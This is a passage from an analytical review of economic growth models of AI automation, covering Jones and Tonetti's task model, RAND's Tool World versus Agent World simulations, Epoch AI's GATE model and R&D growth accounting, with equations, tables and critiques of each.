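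$$\text{TFP growth} = \text{baseline} + s_K \times \text{machines' lead}$$

The baseline is how fast people improve at their tasks, plus growth from any other source. Capital's share of income is $s_K$, and the machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people. For US private business since 1950, the baseline is −0.1 percent a year, capital's share averages 0.35, and the lead is 3.6 percentage points a year. Multiplying the lead by capital's share and adding the baseline gives the recorded TFP growth of about 1.2 percent a year.

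The hard part is estimating the baseline. Workers' productivity rises when they get better at their tasks, but also when machines take over some tasks and more people are free to work on each of the others. To separate the two, Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks firms automate next use, on average, at least as much labour as the typical task that people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often find easy what people find hard, such as solving complex mathematical problems, and the reverse, such as walking. Work that people find hard takes a lot of labour, so it is plausible that machines take it over first. On this assumption, the baseline is at most

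$$2.3 - \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

where 2.3 percent is the yearly growth of labour's productivity, and $x$ is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With $x$ at 1.7 and σ at 0.3, this comes to −0.1.

No statistical agency publishes $x$, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. Its estimates imply that machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

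They then calculate what would have happened if machines had improved as they did but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The already automated tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell to almost nothing, and further improvement in those machines would have added little to growth. Halting the automation of new tasks in 1987 would have removed about half of later TFP growth in retail and software, but only a fifth in the computer industry.

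The 87 percent depended both on automation spreading to new tasks and on machines improving faster than people. Without that faster improvement, the second term in the equation would have been zero and the growth would have disappeared. But the result is evidence against any plan to get lasting growth by improving AI only in a fixed set of tasks.

The estimate also depends heavily on ChatGPT. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called its use the key "weak link" in their results. If $x$ was half of ChatGPT's figure, the machines' lead drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the baseline could be as high as 1.1 percent a year, nearly all of TFP growth. The March draft gives no figure for the lost growth in that case. The choice of σ matters less for the conclusion. At σ = 0.1 the lost share is 57 percent, and at σ = 0.5 it is 134 percent, meaning that productivity would have fallen.

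In this model, as long as capital keeps a steady share of income, each 1 percent fall in the number of human tasks eventually raises output per worker by $1/(1-\sigma)$ percent, or about 1.4 percent at σ = 0.3. If the number of human tasks falls by 1.7 percent a year, output per worker grows by 2.4 percent a year, close to the historical rate. For growth of 10 percent, machines would need to take over 7 percent of the remaining human tasks every year.

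### Two projections

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas improve both machines and people's work, but improve machines much more. In their model, research uses the economy's output as its input, so automation makes both goods and research cheaper. This strengthens the feedback loop between output and research.

In the slower projection, machines keep the lead they have had in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 people are just 13 percent richer than they would have been with constant 2 percent growth. In the faster projection, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. This projection starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, twice the actual rate,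 so the 2060 date is better read as about 40 years after the acceleration begins.

Each projection comes in three versions, because we can't tell from past data what will happen to the last few tasks. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth settles at about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. In the third version, the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. With the slower set of numbers, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years. For most of this century, economic statistics could therefore be consistent with either an eventual explosion or eventual stagnation.

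In the third version, long-run growth depends on a number $\Phi$ that measures how strongly the economy's gains feed back into further gains. If $\Phi$ is below 1, growth settles at

$$g = \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}\, n$$

The slower projection has a $\Phi$ of 0.95. With population growth $n$ of 1 percent, its long-run growth rate is 19 percent a year, though the economy takes well over a century to reach it. A $\Phi$ of 0.9 would give 9 percent, and any value above 1 would lead to an explosion in growth. The slower projection is therefore informative about the next few decades but provides very little information about long-run growth.

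The projections have changed between drafts. In the January draft, income on the slow path was 19 percent above trend by 2060. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones kept the slow path close to the March version but raised growth on the fast path, which he now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", to 13 percent by 2040.

The model cannot show how much of the acceleration comes from automating research. Its laboratories and factories use the same mix of people and machines, so AI never automates only one of them.

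### Bottlenecks in research

The same limits apply within research. Jones notes that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Aghion, Jones and Jones, whose 2019 task model was the starting point for this work, called such limits bottlenecks. As Jones and Tonetti describe that model, growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but tasks that are hard to automate may limit it.

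If AI makes half of all research tasks free, scientists move to the other half, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, effective research effort rises 2.7-fold. With returns to research of one third, the figure from the aggregate data, technology eventually ends up 39 percent higher than it would have been. If AI takes over nine tenths of research tasks, effort rises 27-fold and technology ends up three times as high as it would have been. Both gains are large, but they raise the level of technology, and growth stays faster only if machines keep taking over more of the research work.

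### When automation spreads fast enough

Davidson and colleagues' reply to the bottleneck argument is that growth can still explode if automation keeps spreading fast enough. The task model gives an idea of how fast that is. Suppose that AI capacity per worker grows at a rate $g$. Output per worker can keep up only if the share of tasks left to people shrinks at a rate of at least

$$x = (1-\sigma)\, g$$

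If AI capacity grows by 30 percent a year and σ is 0.3, machines must take over 21 percent of the remaining human tasks each year to keep AI's share of income from falling. At that rate, the share of tasks left to people would halve about every three years, compared with about every 40 years at the historical rate of 1.7 percent. If automation spreads more slowly, the added capacity goes to tasks where AI is already plentiful, and AI's share of income falls. Something similar seems to have happened with computers since 2000.

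In an explosion in the formal sense, output becomes infinite by a certain date. This requires $g$ to rise without limit, so $x$ must too, and the last human task must disappear by that date. The only exception is if new technology makes people better at the remaining tasks at an ever faster rate.

The value of σ also changes what automating a fixed half of production would do. With σ at 1, the economy would grow by 8 percent a year for as long as engineers kept improving chips and software. With σ at 0.3, growth would eventually return to the 1.5 percent it had without AI, though output would remain 2.7 times as high as it would otherwise have been.

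Automation may well keep spreading by itself. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines learn from data, and when σ is below 1 they take over more and more tasks until production relies entirely on capital. This happens because machines in the model improve at the next task to be automated about as fast as at the tasks they already do. Whether real AI systems improve this way is an empirical question, and the paper's illustrations use chosen values rather than estimates.

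### Objections to the slow projection

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the January draft for including little that is specific to AI. One of his objections is that new ideas in the model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. Companies do have reason to do this, since the scarcest tasks earn a growing share of income. But they had the same incentive in the past, so the historical automation rate already includes its effect. The objection holds only if AI makes research easier to redirect than it was, or if the rewards for redirecting it become much larger.

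Coey also objects that the model treats AI research like any other research, so AI cannot speed up its own development. This is true, but it matters less with σ below 1, because making AI a million times more efficient at the tasks it already does then adds little to output. Self-improvement would change the projection only if better AI took over new tasks sooner, by raising $x$.

His doubts about the research equation are more damaging. AI might help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, which would raise the returns to research. In the slower projection those returns are one third, and raising them to just over 0.35 is enough to push $\Phi$ above 1. Growth would then eventually explode instead of settling down. The explosion could still be very distant, since it takes 40 years even in the faster projection, where $\Phi$ is about 2.

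He also suggests adding digital workers, a stock of AI labour that investment can increase. Machines in the model can already replace people completely in any given task, so digital workers add something only if they can do tasks that other machines cannot. This again amounts to claiming that $x$ will rise. The one difference is that digital workers could arrive suddenly, whereas the model assumes that machines overtake people gradually, so that switching brings no immediate gain. If digital workers suddenly became available for a whole range of jobs at a tenth of the usual wage, firms would gain from the switch itself.

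Coey's last point bears most directly on tool AI. In the model, a better computer never makes a person better at a human task. It can only take over tasks, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. Jones gives the example of radiologists. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more of them, with higher pay, because reading scans is only part of the job. One could describe nearly any tool this way, by splitting the job into a part the machine does and a part it doesn't. But if tools do make people steadily better at the remaining work, growth need not fall to 0.5 percent, even if some tasks always need a person. It would fall to whatever rate the tools could sustain. The history does not rule this out, because with a lower $x$ the baseline, which includes people's own improvement, could account for almost all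 past TFP growth.

The blogger at Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but disputes its dates. He expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because he thinks robots should be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. In his view, σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. He notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

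He is right that the timing of automation matters more than σ in this dispute. Under the rule above, machines would have to take over between 21 and 24 percent of the remaining human tasks each year for growth to reach 30 percent while people still do some essential work. That is more than twelve times the historical rate. His evidence that this could happen is much stronger for office work than for physical work. It consists mainly of benchmarks, such as those from the research organisation METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. He simply asserts that the trend extends to robots. Two papers on robot dexterity show that progress is possible, but they don't show that a robot will be able to rewire an old building by 2030.

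σ would not stop mattering either. The author himself expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and the free-task formula applies to energy as much as to labour. The real difference is that an economy can build more power stations, so energy is a looser limit than a fixed number of people. He also thinks that tasks such as dementia care might stay with people without slowing growth, much as Restrepo argues about supplementary work. Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential. If people would happily spend their rising incomes on more machine-made goods, that assumption makes growth look too slow.

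### The last tasks

With σ below 1, partial automation raises output much less than the Davidson model's thresholds imply, and the gains rise steeply as automation nears completion. Under the free-task formula with σ at 0.5, automating the first 90 percent of the economy raises output tenfold, and automating the next 9 percent raises it to a hundred times the original level. A society that stopped at 90 percent would be very rich by today's standards, but it would produce only a tenth of what it could at 99 percent.

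The final tasks are also the ones most likely to need general AI. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay with people for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. Each involves many different situations. Engineers could build a separate narrow system for each task, but driverless cars show how long that can take. Jones points out that they are still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a 2005 desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. Many of the remaining tasks are too small to justify that much effort, whereas a general system could spread its cost over all of them. The need for general AI is an inference from the kind of work that is left, since the models don't measure how general an AI system is. Such an AI would not necessarily have to work unsupervised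 or do research.

Jones adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its risks sooner. The benefits arrive only after machines have strengthened nearly every link, but breaking one link can do great damage. He gives the example of a system with superhuman programming skill that helps an attacker break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. Unlimited free software would add about 2 percent to GDP at σ = 0.5, while an attack that stopped payments for a week could halt far more than 2 percent of the economy's work.

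## Simulations of an economy with AI tools and one with autonomous AI

The models so far vary how much work AI takes over, but none of them compares AI that assists people with AI that replaces them. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the US policy research organisation RAND, makes the most direct comparison. It simulates two versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people. In Agent World, AI can do any job at least as well as a person, and firms can run as many copies as their computers allow. GDP grows by an average of 2.0 percent a year in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World. Much of this difference comes from what Sytsma leaves out of each world, so it doesn't measure the value of autonomy alone.

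### The equations

In Tool World, people do all the production work:

$$Y = K^{0.35} (A L)^{0.65}$$

In Agent World, $N$ agents join them:

$$Y = K^{0.35} \left[ A \, (L + \omega N) \right]^{0.65}$$

The parameter $\omega$ is how many workers one agent replaces, and Sytsma varies it from 1 to 10. An agent that runs nonstop works about four times as many hours as an employee, and it might also work twice as fast.

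The two worlds also differ in research effort, $R$. With $L_R$ human researchers and $N_R$ agents in research,

$$R_{\text{tool}} = (1+\psi_T)\,L_R \qquad R_{\text{agent}} = L_R + \psi_A N_R$$

Tools multiply each researcher's output by between 1.1 and 1.9. An agent does the work of between 1 and 20 researchers. Human researchers start at 0.5 percent of the workforce, and that share grows by 1.8 percent a year. Technology then improves at the rate

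$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = c \, R \, A^{-0.55}$$

where Sytsma sets $c$ so that TFP growth starts at 0.9 percent. The exponent of 0.55 follows from his printed equation, and it is far more generous than the value of about 3 that fits the aggregate US data. It implies that 1 percent more research eventually improves technology by 1.8 percent, when the usual estimate is a third of a percent.

The number of agents depends on computing power. The economy spends between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP on computers each year, and their price falls by 15 percent a year. Sometime between 2026 and 2030, agents become able to replicate themselves, and from then on each unit of computing power supports more agents as computing gets cheaper. By 2045, computing costs about 4 percent of its 2025 price, and in the most favourable case a dollar buys more than 600 times as many agents as in 2025.

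### A thousand runs

Sytsma runs the simulation 1,000 times, each time with a random draw from the ranges for the uncertain numbers.

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

The median growth gap between Agent World and Tool World is 2.6 percentage points. By 2045, Agent World's GDP is on average 3.55 times Tool World's, rounded to 3.6 in the study's summary and to "three times" and "nearly four times" elsewhere. A few extreme runs, in which Agent World's lead reaches several orders of magnitude, pull this average up. A single run with a thousandfold lead adds 1 to the average ratio over 1,000 runs. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be only about 1.65 times as large as Tool World's.

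Tool World grows faster in 2 percent of the runs, by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Sytsma attributes this to the agents in these runs being inefficient and short of computing power. The result may also arise partly because, in the equations, human researchers have AI tools in Tool World but not in Agent World. A real economy with agents would keep its tools, so these runs give little reason to prefer tools to agents.

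To find out which assumptions matter most, Sytsma trains a statistical model to predict the growth gap and then shuffles the values of one assumption at a time to see how much worse the predictions get. The number of agents that a unit of computing power can run matters most. The share of GDP spent on computing and the agents' productivity in research also matter a lot. He grades the evidence for the spending range as weak and the ranges for the other two as "highly speculative".

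Sytsma's range for the most important number, the computing an agent needs, doesn't fit his own benchmark, the human brain. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ computations a second, an agent that works a federal employee's hours needs about a quarter of a petaFLOP-day per calendar day (a petaFLOP-day is the amount of computing a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ computations a second). Sytsma's range runs from 100 to 100,000 petaFLOP-days, so even the agent that needs the least computing needs some 400 times as much as the benchmark implies. Allowing for software less efficient than the brain may be sensible, and the low end of his range does fall within Restrepo's range for the brain. But if the benchmark is right, agents would be far more plentiful than in any of the 1,000 runs.

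Recent data narrow some of these ranges. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share and well above the bottom of Sytsma's range. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, so a 600-fold fall would take less than three years at that pace. Epoch also estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million copies of a leading model at once, at least three times the number of human researchers in the world. Today's systems cannot do every job as well as a person, whereas Sytsma assumes his agents can from the start.

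### What Tool World would have to offer instead

Sytsma also calculates how large Tool World's other benefits, such as safety or stability, would have to be for a society to value the two economies equally. He assumes a planner who discounts future output at 8 percent a year, and he varies how risk-averse the planner is.

| Risk aversion | 0.5 (low) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
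| Extra output Tool World needs | 23% | 21% | 18% | 14% | 10% |
| As a multiple of 2025 GDP | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The multiples are totals for the twenty years, so a very cautious planner would choose Tool World if its safety were worth a little over one year's GDP. Caution lowers the figure because much of Agent World's advantage comes from a few lucky runs. The discount rate also lowers it, since a dollar of output in 2045 counts as 21 cents. Sytsma calculates that the range would rise to 2.4–7.7 times GDP if the growth gap lasted beyond 2045.

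He also estimates the value of agents becoming able to replicate one year earlier. The median is 60 percent of GDP, and the middle 90 percent of runs range from 20 to 380 percent. However, this calculation moves the entire path of output forward by a year, so it includes growth that would have happened anyway. The same formula gives nearly 20 percent of GDP for an economy that grows by 1.8 percent a year without any AI, so about a third of the median value is unrelated to agents.

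### What the two worlds leave out

In Tool World, AI helps researchers and affects the rest of the economy only through the technology they discover. The simulation therefore omits AI that assists workers in production, such as a customer-service assistant, and narrow AI that takes over production tasks, such as a program that processes invoices or a driverless lorry.

The tools also never get better. Each run fixes the boost to researchers for all twenty years, even as computing gets 26 times cheaper. This amounts to a one-time increase in research effort, and it produces a small gain. (The printed equations give a larger one, about 7 percent of GDP by 2045 for a boost in the middle of the range, compared with the 3 percent in the results. The difference may lie in the calibration, which already counts some AI help in 2025.)

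In the Davidson model, which assumes that tasks substitute for one another fairly easily, automating a quarter of production raised long-run growth from 1.5 to 3.7 percent a year without any AI in research. That economy fits neither of Sytsma's worlds, and narrow automation would account for some of the 3.8-point gap between them. Sytsma acknowledges that his scenarios are extremes that bound the possible outcomes, and he finds the result unsurprising because he defined Tool World as an economy limited by its population.

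Agent World errs in the other direction. Its equation adds agents to workers, so no task ever needs a person and there are no weak links. It also omits a separate supply of robots, although software can't do physical work such as unloading a lorry without them. Sytsma expects much lower growth if people and AI turn out to be complements, as he says studies of current systems find. As a rough guide, the free-task formula gives a 68 percent rise in output at an elasticity of 0.3 if AI makes 70 percent of the economy's work free and the rest still needs people. That is about the size of Agent World's lead in a typical run, but a limit at that level would rule out the extreme runs that produce the high average.

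For Agent World, Sytsma also assumes that agents reliably do what people want and cause no accidents, and that the workers they displace move smoothly into other jobs or leisure. He includes none of the costs of reaching that state. The 3.8 points are therefore closer to an upper bound on the benefit of agents under his other assumptions than to a forecast.

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) uses a simulation to compare China and the United States, and also finds that output grows far faster when AI produces on its own than when production depends on human labour. Almost any growth model would show faster growth with autonomous AI once machines can add to the workforce without limit, but the size of the difference depends on the assumptions. Published forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent, according to AI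 Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

### Research and production in one package

Every run of Agent World puts agents into both production and research, so no run isolates the contribution of either. The published equations don't specify how many agents go to each, which matters because a small number of agents has a far larger effect in research than in production. In an economy with 1,000 workers, 5 of them researchers, adding 50 agents exactly as productive as people would eventually raise output by about 5 percent if they all worked in production. If they all worked in research, the number of researchers would rise from 5 to 55. With ten agents for every human researcher throughout the twenty years, Sytsma's equation would put technology at nearly four times the level it would otherwise have reached, or 1.7 times with the exponent of 3 from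 the aggregate data.

In Sytsma's simulations, Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World when agents make up less than 25 percent of researchers. When they make up at least 90 percent, its growth is much higher than Tool World's by 2045. The study's summary gives the difference as 25 points or more, but the body gives 15 points in one place and 30 in another. Sytsma concludes that partly integrating agents into research may capture only a fraction of the benefits.

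But a percentage share is a misleading scale here. When agents make up half of all researchers, there is one agent per human researcher, compared with nine at 90 percent, 99 at 99 percent and 999 at 99.9 percent. All the runs with nine or more agents per human researcher fall into the same group, so the jump could simply reflect a vast number of agents. These runs also have the most agents available for production.

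Sytsma's data on this group suggest that production matters more by the end. Technology quadruples by 2045, which requires average growth of about 7 percent a year. TFP growth dips around 2040 as ideas get harder to find, then recovers to 1.4 times its initial rate. If that initial rate is the 0.9 percent in the calibration, TFP growth ends at about 1.3 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a quadrupling of technology. At either rate, though, a growth lead of 25 percentage points would have to come mostly from the rising number of agents at work. The split is approximate because these are averages over very different runs.

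The ranking of assumptions slightly supports the opposite conclusion, since the agents' productivity in research predicts the growth gap better than their productivity in production does. This may be partly because Sytsma varies research productivity over a range twice as wide. A run with agents in only one of the two sectors would settle the question, but he reports no such run.

### GATE, a simulation of automated production

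Epoch AI's GATE model comes closer to isolating production. As *GATE* (2025) explains, the model has three linked parts. In the first, the economy spends money on chips and on research into better chips and software, which together determine effective compute. In the second, compute determines what AI can do. Once automation begins, every tenfold increase in the compute behind the largest AI system adds an equal share of tasks, until AI can do them all. The rest of the compute runs "digital workers" on the tasks that AI can already do. In the third, people and digital workers produce output, part of which pays for more AI:

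$$Y = A \, T^{1-\alpha-\mu} K^{\alpha} F^{\mu}$$

$T$ combines all labour tasks, and $F$ is land and natural resources. The default elasticity between tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks left to people limit output. An imaginary planner decides how much to consume and invest.

In GATE, $A$ never changes, and neither people nor AI do research on drugs, crops or materials. Growth comes from using AI in production and from better chips and software. This makes GATE a useful counterpart to Sytsma's study, though it doesn't remove research automation entirely. Chips and software improve with research spending, regardless of how many engineers are available to hire. An economy that grows by 20 percent a year can raise its research budget at the same rate, but it cannot train engineers that fast. GATE assumes that the extra money can still buy research, which in practice AI might have to do.

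Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world economic growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. They then turned on three optional features of the model that slow growth. The first lowers investors' return from AI research because competitors share the benefits. The second has investors believe there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. The third assumes that displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent at around full automation.

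The last column of the table shows how far output could rise if a society stopped at partial automation, given unlimited computing power and enough time for ordinary capital to catch up. The growth rates don't measure this potential rise, though they are easy to misread that way. The column is calculated from GATE's equations and ignores limits on land and resources.

| Version | Tasks automated | Growth per year at that point | Most that output could rise if automation stopped there |
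|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 30% | above 20% | 2.5 times |
| Default | 50–70% | above 30% | 5.8 to 21 times |
| All three features on | 40% | 12% | 2.2 times |

Growing at 20 percent a year, the economy would complete a 2.5-fold gain in five years. Output per person would then stop growing, since GATE has no other source of progress. The fast growth at 30 percent automation is a one-time rise in the level of output, which happens within a few years as the economy moves toward much more automation. Fast growth lasts only if AI keeps taking over new tasks, as Jones and Tonetti found for past automation.

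The gain in output also depends on whether displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks. If they all can, automating 30 percent of tasks can raise output by up to 2.5 times, compared with up to 1.7 times if none can. GATE models only these two extremes, so it doesn't account for people who retrain slowly or move to another city.

### How far to trust GATE

GATE starts in 2025, so some of its predictions can already be compared with events. With its default settings, growth reaches 23 percent a year in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Turning on the feature that lowers the return to research barely changes this investment, and adding investor uncertainty reduces it only to about 15 percent of output. Actual AI investment is far lower, even in the United States, where the boom has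 doubled its share of GDP.

Potlogea and Ho take this partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI. They also accept that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see, which seems at least as likely. Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), identifies one possible flaw, which is that the model lets software without a body replace people in every task, even though much of that work would need robots that somebody has to design and build. The enormous investment in the model depends on the prospect of automating everything soon, so it would shrink if physical work took decades longer to automate than office work.

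The blog post *On not feeling the AGI* objects that GATE ignores regulation, law and social resistance, which it says matter most if there is no takeoff, meaning no sudden, runaway improvement in AI. A commenter on the post argues that the model's design rules out Baumol effects, in which people spend a growing share of their income on things that are hard to produce more efficiently, such as nursing care. This is only partly right. GATE has a single final product, so it cannot show spending shifting from cheap goods to expensive services, but it does let slow tasks hold back fast ones.

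Some AI researchers think GATE is too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, in a review for Epoch AI, calls some of its assumptions "fatal" because they amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE cannot represent a rapid loop of AI improving its own software. Progress in the model depends on spending, so software could become many times more efficient in a year only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates.

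The economist Ben Golub, who also reviewed the model for Epoch AI, praises its treatment of technology but questions the fixed elasticity between tasks. An AI system that handles routine work today may make an experienced employee more valuable, and a later version may supervise or replace that employee. Golub suspects that many of GATE's qualitative predictions would change if the elasticity were allowed to vary. Sytsma's model is even more limited in this way. AI is either a tool or an agent for all twenty years, so neither simulation can show the same systems starting as tools and gradually becoming agents.

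## How much past growth came from research

Neither simulation cleanly separates the gains due to automating research and automating production, but past growth offers some evidence of their relative size. Several heads of AI companies expect research to matter most. Dario Amodei of Anthropic lists five ways AI could benefit humanity, three of which are research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind talks of curing all diseases and "solving" energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI compares AI to the transistor, which spread through the whole economy, but still expects AI's effect on scientific progress to surpass everything else.

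Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett summarise and dispute these views in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They accept that an AI that could only do research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they deny that research would be the most valuable use of an AI that could also do other work.

### The accounting

Growth accounting divides growth in labour productivity (output per hour worked) into capital deepening (more capital per hour), a more skilled workforce, and TFP growth. Erdil and Barnett estimate in four steps how much of US labour productivity growth came from R&D, meaning the organised work that firms, governments and universities record as research and development.

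1. Between 1988 and 2022, labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year and TFP by about 0.8 percent.
2. R&D that private firms paid for contributed 0.2 points of the TFP growth.
3. Government R&D contributed about a quarter of TFP growth, which is another 0.2 points.
4. Together that makes 0.4 points, or half of TFP growth and about 20 percent of labour productivity growth.

Capital deepening, or growth in capital per worker, accounted for around half of labour productivity growth. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of known techniques. Capital deepening contributed about five times as much to growth as private R&D did, which is similar to the ratio of US spending on the two, about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private R&D.

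Erdil and Barnett then compare the effects of more labour and more research on output. With a labour elasticity of 0.6, 1 percent more labour raises output by 0.6 percent. They put the elasticity for R&D at about a fifth of that, or 0.12, without showing how they calculated it. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They therefore argue that automating ordinary work would create the most economic value, because the economy spends the most on it.

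### Checking the figures

Newer data barely change the totals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts labour productivity growth at 2.0 percent a year from 1987 to 2024. Capital deepening contributed 0.9 percentage points, a more skilled workforce 0.3 and TFP 0.9. (The parts add up to 2.1 because of rounding.) Private R&D again contributes 0.2 points of the TFP growth.

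That 0.2-point estimate depends partly on an assumption. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) explains that the agency multiplies the yearly increase in the stock of private R&D, as a share of output, by an assumed return of 30 percent. A contribution of 0.2 points therefore means the stock grew each year by about two thirds of a percent of output. If the true return were 60 percent, the contribution would be 0.4 points.

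The government figure comes from Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*. They identified the significant postwar changes in five US agencies' research budgets that economic conditions had not plausibly caused, and tracked productivity for up to 15 years afterwards. When a budget increase for civilian research added 1 percent to the government's stock of R&D, business TFP eventually rose by about 0.2 percent. Part of that rise came from schools, roads and other infrastructure that state and local governments built in the same years. Excluding that part, the rise is about 0.11 percent.

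Erdil and Barnett's "quarter" matches the first version of the study, as ITIF's *Govt R&D Appropriations Account for About One Quarter of Business Sector TFP* (2023) reported it. The December 2025 revision lowers the postwar average to a fifth. This makes almost no difference to their calculation, because the contribution for 1990 to 2021 is 0.19 points a year. However, the study counts defence research as contributing zero, since its estimates range from negative to strongly positive. Zero is probably too low, given that military funding helped develop the computer and the internet.

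The accounting also omits what firms gain from their own research. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* page says the 0.2 points cover only spillovers, meaning benefits to firms other than the one that paid for the research. When a drug company earns money from its own discovery, the gain appears under capital deepening, because the national accounts treat R&D as a capital asset. The agency's index for these direct gains, in the *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* table on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service, implies another 0.13 points a year between 1987 and 2024. With these gains included, research accounts for 0.52 points, or about a quarter of labour productivity growth.

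### Capital that research made worthwhile

Capital deepening, the biggest item in Erdil and Barnett's accounting, raises a harder problem because growth accounting credits only the immediate cause of a gain. When a firm buys faster computers, the gain counts as more capital, not as the work of the engineers who made the computers faster. The Bureau's technical note acknowledges this. Measured at constant prices, US private business had about 140 times as much computer equipment in 2024 as in 1987. It is hard to believe that firms would have bought that much more equipment if computers had not improved since 1987.

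Growth theory gives a rough correction. If capital has an exponent of one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1 percent at first, and by 1.5 percent once firms have added capital in proportion. This correction raises research's contribution from 0.52 points to 0.78. It also applies to better management and any other source of TFP growth, so not all of the capital deepening can be attributed to research.

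Some economists go further and attribute all TFP growth to research. Bloom and colleagues do this when they estimate how fast ideas get harder to find, as do Fernald and Jones (2014) in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*. Fernald and Jones attribute growth of 1.61 percent a year to ideas, and divide it by growth in research effort of 4.2 percent to get an elasticity of 0.38. The table shows how much these choices matter, using the Bureau's figures for 1987 to 2024 and Fieldhouse and Mertens's 0.19 points.

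| What counts as research's contribution | Points a year | Share of labour productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spillovers from private and government R&D | 0.39 | 20% |
| The same, plus direct returns to the firms | 0.52 | 26% |
| The same, plus the capital that followed | 0.78 | 39% |
| The same, if all TFP growth came from research | 1.55 | 77% |

The 20 percent is therefore best read as a low estimate. The 77 percent is almost certainly too high, because TFP differs between countries and periods for many reasons besides research. Jones, who helped develop the research-driven theory, attributes part of US growth since 1950 to people and capital moving to where they produce more, and a quarter of recent growth to education. His accounting attributes no growth to capital deepening, which is almost half of the total in the official figures. The exercise by Jones and Tonetti that held automation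 at its 1950 level instead divides growth by which tasks machines took over, and doesn't measure how much research it took to invent the machines.

### Research that the statistics miss

Some of the TFP growth that Erdil and Barnett credit to other sources may come from research that official R&D figures leave out, most obviously research done abroad. Singapore's growth depends partly on discoveries made elsewhere, and even the US, with far more scientists, uses German chemistry and Japanese electronics. Jones (2023) argues in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* that long-run growth in living standards depends on how fast the number of people searching for ideas grows worldwide. The Bureau's estimate covers only US R&D financed by private firms, so if foreign ideas raise American productivity, the gain looks like unexplained TFP growth or "diffusion".

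Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2020) note in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* that US R&D statistics also exclude businesses with fewer than five employees, some of which are start-ups built around an invention. In a European survey from 2016, firms said that R&D made up only 55 percent of their innovation spending. Most of the rest went on equipment and software for putting new ideas to use.

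Learning by doing is harder to classify. Aircraft makers get much faster at building a given model as they build more of it, but this learning starts only after somebody has designed the aircraft. An ironworks at Horndal in Sweden is a better example of progress without research, because its productivity rose with no apparent investment. Nobody knows how much of the economy resembles each case.

Erdil and Barnett can accept much of this, because their claim is about formal R&D, not technology in general. New technology also needs people to build laboratories, make instruments, run factories and install the finished product. They expect AI to speed up science mainly by doing this work. Their position is reasonable, but it makes their disagreement with Amodei and the others smaller than it first appears. If cheap AI labour builds ten times as many laboratories and this speeds up medicine, they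 would attribute the progress to automation outside R&D, while Hassabis would probably call it a scientific revolution.

### The return on research

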